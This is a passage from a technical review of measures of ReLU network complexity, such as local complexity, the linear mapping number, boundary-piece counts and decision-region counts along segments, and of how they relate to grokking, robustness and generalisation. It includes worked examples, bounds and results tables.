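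During the final fall, the boundaries between linear regions moved away from the data and towards the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Humayun and colleagues tracked this movement on planes through three training images. Late in the training of one network, two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two squares of the same size farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018. They argue that grokking happens because the network becomes affine over larger areas around the training points, while the many bends near the decision boundary let it change sharply between classes.

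The main evidence for this explanation is that the two changes happen at about the same time. A large linear region around an image does not by itself make the network robust to small alterations of that image, because an affine function can be steep. Humayun and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the boundaries move so late.

The "always" in the title of *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why* is too strong. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input during training, keeps the boundaries between linear regions close to the data. Adding it to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 removed the delayed robustness. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on ImageNet, local complexity kept rising throughout training.

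They also describe local complexity as tied to the VC dimension but give no proof. The VC dimension is a property of the architecture, so it stays fixed during training while local complexity changes.

The method also runs on networks with smooth activation functions, because it only checks the signs of the units' inputs. Humayun and colleagues found that the count fell late in training in two transformers with GELU units, one trained on modular addition and one on Shakespeare's text. These networks have no linear regions, so the count does not measure region density in them.

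Exact counts by Qi and colleagues show that a late fall in the number of regions near the data need not mean fewer regions overall. In their networks trained on 200 or 500 randomly labelled points, the number of regions in the whole square was still rising between epochs 10,000 and 50,000. Both results can hold because regions can accumulate near the decision boundary while they thin out around the data. Random labels may also postpone the fall, which came later in Humayun and colleagues' experiments when there were more randomly labelled images to memorise.

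*Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) lists the movement of linear regions as one of several proposed explanations of grokking. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) proposes another, which does not involve linear regions. In this explanation, the weights that give a low training loss only partly overlap with those that give a low validation loss. Training can first reach weights that suit only the training data. The training loss is still above zero when every training label is correct, so the weights keep moving and may later enter the overlap.

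### Local complexity with noisy biases

Patel and Montúfar define a version of local complexity that is easier to use in proofs. They add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every bias. The density at an input x is the amount of region boundary per unit of volume in a tiny ball around x, averaged over the noise. For one-dimensional inputs this is the number of breakpoints per unit of length, and for two-dimensional inputs it is the length of boundary per unit of area. Local complexity is this density averaged over the data.

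Consider a single unit max(0, wx − b), where b is normally distributed with mean β and standard deviation σ. Its breakpoint is at b/w, and the density of the breakpoint at x is |w| × ρ(wx), where ρ is the density of b. For w = 2, β = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is about 8.0 at x = 0.5, 1.1 at x = 0.6 and 0.003 at x = 0.7. The density integrates to 1 because the unit has exactly one breakpoint.

For a whole network, local complexity is

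the sum over all hidden units of E[ ‖∇z(x)‖ × ρ(z(x)) × a(x) ].

The symbols mean the same as in Hanin and Rolnick's formula for the expected number of breakpoints, which contains the same three factors. But Hanin and Rolnick average over random weights, while Patel and Montúfar average over the data and over small changes to one network's biases.

The noise makes the measure change smoothly with the weights, whereas the raw count can jump. However, the measure depends on σ. In the example, doubling σ halves the density at the breakpoint. The measure also depends on how the weights represent the function. Halving w and β and doubling the unit's output weight leaves the function unchanged, but the same noise then moves the breakpoint twice as far, so the density there also halves.

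### Bounds on steepness, rank and weight size

Patel and Montúfar connect local complexity to the steepness of the network around the data. They measure this steepness by total variation, the average length of the output's gradient over the data. For any hidden layer, the length of the output's gradient is at most the sum of the gradient lengths of that layer's units times the greatest steepness of the layers that follow. The formula for local complexity contains the same gradient lengths, so total variation is at most a constant times local complexity times that greatest steepness, apart from correction terms.

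Low total variation can rule out adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier with a one-dimensional input gives a point a score above γ, and the data density is at least c throughout an interval around that point. Changing the label within the interval would require the score to fall by more than γ, which would add more than cγ to the total variation. So if the total variation is at most cγ, the interval contains no adversarial example. Patel and Montúfar prove this only for one-dimensional inputs.

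Local complexity alone does not determine total variation. Multiplying a network's output weights by 0.001 divides total variation by 1,000 but leaves local complexity unchanged, because the hidden units stay the same. The sawtooth of height 0.001 therefore has the same local complexity as the one of height 1.

Another bound concerns the rank of a layer, which is the number of independent directions in which its units' inputs can vary when the network's input changes slightly. Patel and Montúfar argue that local complexity must be low if the average rank over the data is low and the gradients are moderate. Their published inequality omits a factor that grows with the layer's width. For example, in a network with one input, a layer of 100 identical units has rank 1, but it has 100 times the local complexity of one unit because the noise separates the units' boundaries. Conversely, low local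 complexity limits the number of directions in which a layer responds strongly.

They also state a bound in terms of representation cost, the smallest weight norm with which the architecture can compute a given function. The bound fails as stated, because shrinking the output weights lowers the representation cost of the function without changing local complexity. A bound of this kind does hold for the norm of the network's actual weights, which weight decay reduces during training by penalising large weights.

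In their experiments on MNIST using networks with one hidden layer, local complexity tended to fall earlier and reach a lower final value when weight decay was stronger. Humayun and colleagues instead found that weight decay sometimes sped up the movement of the boundaries and sometimes delayed it.

Patel and Montúfar reproduced the late fall in local complexity and the rise in robustness on 1,000 MNIST images, using a fully connected network with four layers of 200 units. Total variation also fell when the initial weights were twice their usual size. With the usual initial weights, local complexity still fell and robustness still rose, but total variation sometimes increased. They estimated that the later layers had become steeper, which is consistent with the bound. They saw similar trends on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, although fully connected networks perform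 poorly on these datasets. They leave a bound on the generalisation gap to future work.

### The linear mapping number

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, estimate how many different linear maps a network uses on a given set of samples. For each pair of samples, they move from one to the other in 20 equal steps and fit a straight line to each of the network's outputs. The r² of each fit is the share of the output's variation that the line accounts for. It is 1 if the output changes linearly and 0 if the output rises and then falls symmetrically. They define the similarity of the two samples as the average r² over the outputs.

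If the samples formed c equal groups, with similarity 1 within each group and 0 between groups, the number of linear maps would be c. Real similarities lie in between, so Liu and colleagues do not sort the samples into groups. They place the similarities in a matrix, take the absolute values of its eigenvalues and scale these to add up to 1. If the results are p₁, p₂ and so on, the linear mapping number is

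2 to the power −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

For two samples with similarity s, the scaled eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The linear mapping number is 1 if s = 1, about 1.75 if s = ½, and 2 if s = 0.

Unlike the region count, the linear mapping number hardly changes when a sawtooth of height 0.001 is added to a line that rises by 1 between the samples, because r² stays close to 1. It also applies to smooth networks. But it cannot exceed the number of samples, and it does not measure how complicated the function is between them. For two samples at the ends of the function, the number is 2 whether the function is a single tent or a sawtooth with a million pieces.

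Liu and colleagues trained small networks with a smooth activation function on three tasks: addition modulo 31, composing permutations of four objects, and comparing two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit (XOR). They trained on 80% of all possible inputs. On modular addition, the network had memorised the training set by step 200 but generalised only around step 7,600.

The linear mapping number fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation on all three tasks. It had an almost linear relation to test loss, while the size of the weights had a more complicated one. On the XOR task, the number rose from about 15 to about 20 after the network had generalised, and then fell again. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network used three maps per digit when it treated the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) alike, and four when it treated them separately. They did not check this by examining the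 network's internals.

These results come from the part of the network between the first hidden layer and the output. When Liu and colleagues started from the embeddings (the network's learned representation of its inputs) or from the second hidden layer, the number levelled off soon after memorisation and did not predict the later generalisation. Applying the measure to a new network therefore requires knowing which layer to start from. A low value alone also does not show that a network will generalise, since an untrained network is close to linear and has learned nothing. The three tasks have only about 600 to 1,000 possible inputs each.

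### Pieces of the decision boundary

Most linear regions of a classifier may have no effect on its predictions. For example, suppose a classifier predicts class 1 where the score max(0, x) + max(0, y) − 1 is positive. The score has four linear regions, but it is negative throughout the one where x and y are both negative. The decision boundary passes through the other three and consists of two half-lines and the segment that joins them. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, count these boundary pieces instead of regions, which gives three here.

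Their algorithm writes the network's score as F − G, where F and G are each the maximum of a list of affine functions. Each ReLU layer preserves this form because max(0, F − G) = max(F, G) − G. The decision boundary is where F = G. The algorithm finds its pieces by taking the maximum over both lists combined and locating where the largest function switches between F's list and G's. In the example, F is the maximum of 0, x, y and x + y, and G is the constant 1, so the three pieces lie on the lines x = 1, y = 1 and x + y = 1.

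Piwek and colleagues tested whether methods that make classifiers more robust also simplify the boundary. They used two spiral-shaped classes in the plane and networks with two hidden layers of 30 units. One method adds random noise to the training points, and the other trains on adversarial examples. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Training | Boundary pieces | Linear regions | Test accuracy | Robustness to noise |
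|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 2,432 | 50.2% | Not measured |
| Standard | 377 | 1,915 | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| With random noise | 272 | 1,493 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| With adversarial examples | 259 | 1,241 | 99.4% | 98.9% |

Both methods reduced the number of boundary pieces, by 28% and 31%, but they also reduced the total number of regions, by 22% and 35%. This experiment therefore does not show that the boundary count is the better indicator. Test accuracy also rose, because standard training sometimes missed the spiral's shape. On an easier task with nine clusters, adding noise raised the average number of regions from 190 to 216. The number of boundary pieces fell from 43 to 41, a drop smaller than the typical variation between runs. Piwek and colleagues also found that the boundary count peaked later in training than the total count.

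Untrained networks had the simplest boundaries but classified no better than chance, so comparing boundaries makes sense only between networks that fit the data. The count also does not measure the length or arrangement of the pieces. The algorithm is impractical for large networks, particularly those with many inputs or layers.

### Decision regions along a segment

In *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) count an image classifier's decision regions along the straight segment between two random training images. They check the predicted label at 200 evenly spaced points, count the runs of consecutive points with the same label, and average the count over 100 segments. Somepalli and colleagues introduced a version for planes in 2022.

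A bend in the score affects the number of decision regions only if it helps to change the label. The sawtooth with 2²⁰ linear pieces has one decision region if the threshold is below 0, since the score is then always above it, but 2²⁰ + 1 if the threshold is ½. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change the count, nor does rewriting the weights in a way that preserves the function.

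Li and colleagues trained three architectures (ResNet18, EfficientNetB0 and SENet18) on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Networks with fewer decision regions had smaller generalisation gaps, with a correlation of 0.98 within each architecture and 0.93 across all three. For nine architectures, the correlations ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 on CIFAR-10, from 0.84 to 0.98 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.78 to 0.97 on ImageNet.

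High learning rates and small batches reduced both the number of regions and the generalisation gap, so the experiments do not show that fewer regions cause better generalisation. The correlation is still informative, because two common alternatives did poorly in a similar comparison on ResNet18: the distance of the weights from their initial values, and the margin between the correct class's score and the next highest.

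The correlation appeared only late in training. For ResNet18, the averages over all settings were:

| Epoch | Correlation | Generalisation gap (percentage points) | Decision regions per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.53 | 11.2 | 3.14 |
| 40 | −0.29 | 7.3 | 3.02 |
| 60 | 0.35 | 18.2 | 3.10 |
| 80 | 0.77 | 26.7 | 3.22 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 30.4 | 3.25 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 31.6 | 3.26 |

Between epochs 20 and 200, the gap almost tripled while the average number of regions rose by only 4%. The count can therefore rank finished networks, but it does not track the gap during training. The same count can also occur with different gaps. When Li and colleagues added randomly cropped and flipped training images, the gap shrank even among networks with similar counts.

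### Why a large learning rate might reduce the count

Li and colleagues prove a bound for networks with one hidden layer, no biases and output weights fixed at 1 or −1, trained by gradient descent on the squared error. The proof has three steps:

1. Along a segment, each unit switches at most once, and a unit that switches is on at exactly one end. The number of bends is therefore at most the number of units that are on at the two ends combined. Each linear piece can cross zero at most once, so the number of decision regions is at most that number plus 2.
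2. The more units are on at the training points, the more sharply the training loss curves as the weights change.
3. Experiments have found that gradient descent often settles where this curvature is about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Li and colleagues assume curvature of this order. A larger η then means lower curvature, and so fewer active units and fewer regions.

For N training points of length at least r and a learning rate η, the average number of regions is at most of order N/(r²η). With 50,000 images scaled to length 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, this expression equals 500,000, while the measured averages are about 3. Li and colleagues point out that the factor N is unavoidable in the worst case, where the points lie on a line with alternating labels. The theorem does not cover batch size, and it bounds the number of regions, not the generalisation gap.

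### Dependence on the segment

Two stretches of a segment with the same label may belong to one decision region that connects outside the segment. Li and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Nguyen and colleagues that, under certain conditions, each class forms a single connected region in the full input space. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) presents evidence that decision regions in image classifiers are connected and that any loop within one can shrink to a point without leaving it. If each class has one region, the number of decision regions in the whole input space would equal the number of classes for every network, so it could not predict test error. The count along segments would measure how often a straight line leaves a region and comes back, which depends on the regions' shapes.

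The count also depends on the length of the segment. When Li and colleagues extended the segments at both ends by three times their original length, the average for ResNet18 rose from 3.56 to 6.39 regions, while the correlation with the gap fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. When they replaced the segments with planes or spaces of up to five dimensions, the correlations on CIFAR-10 were between 0.84 and 0.99. The ranking of networks is thus fairly stable across these choices, but counts from different kinds of slices are not comparable.
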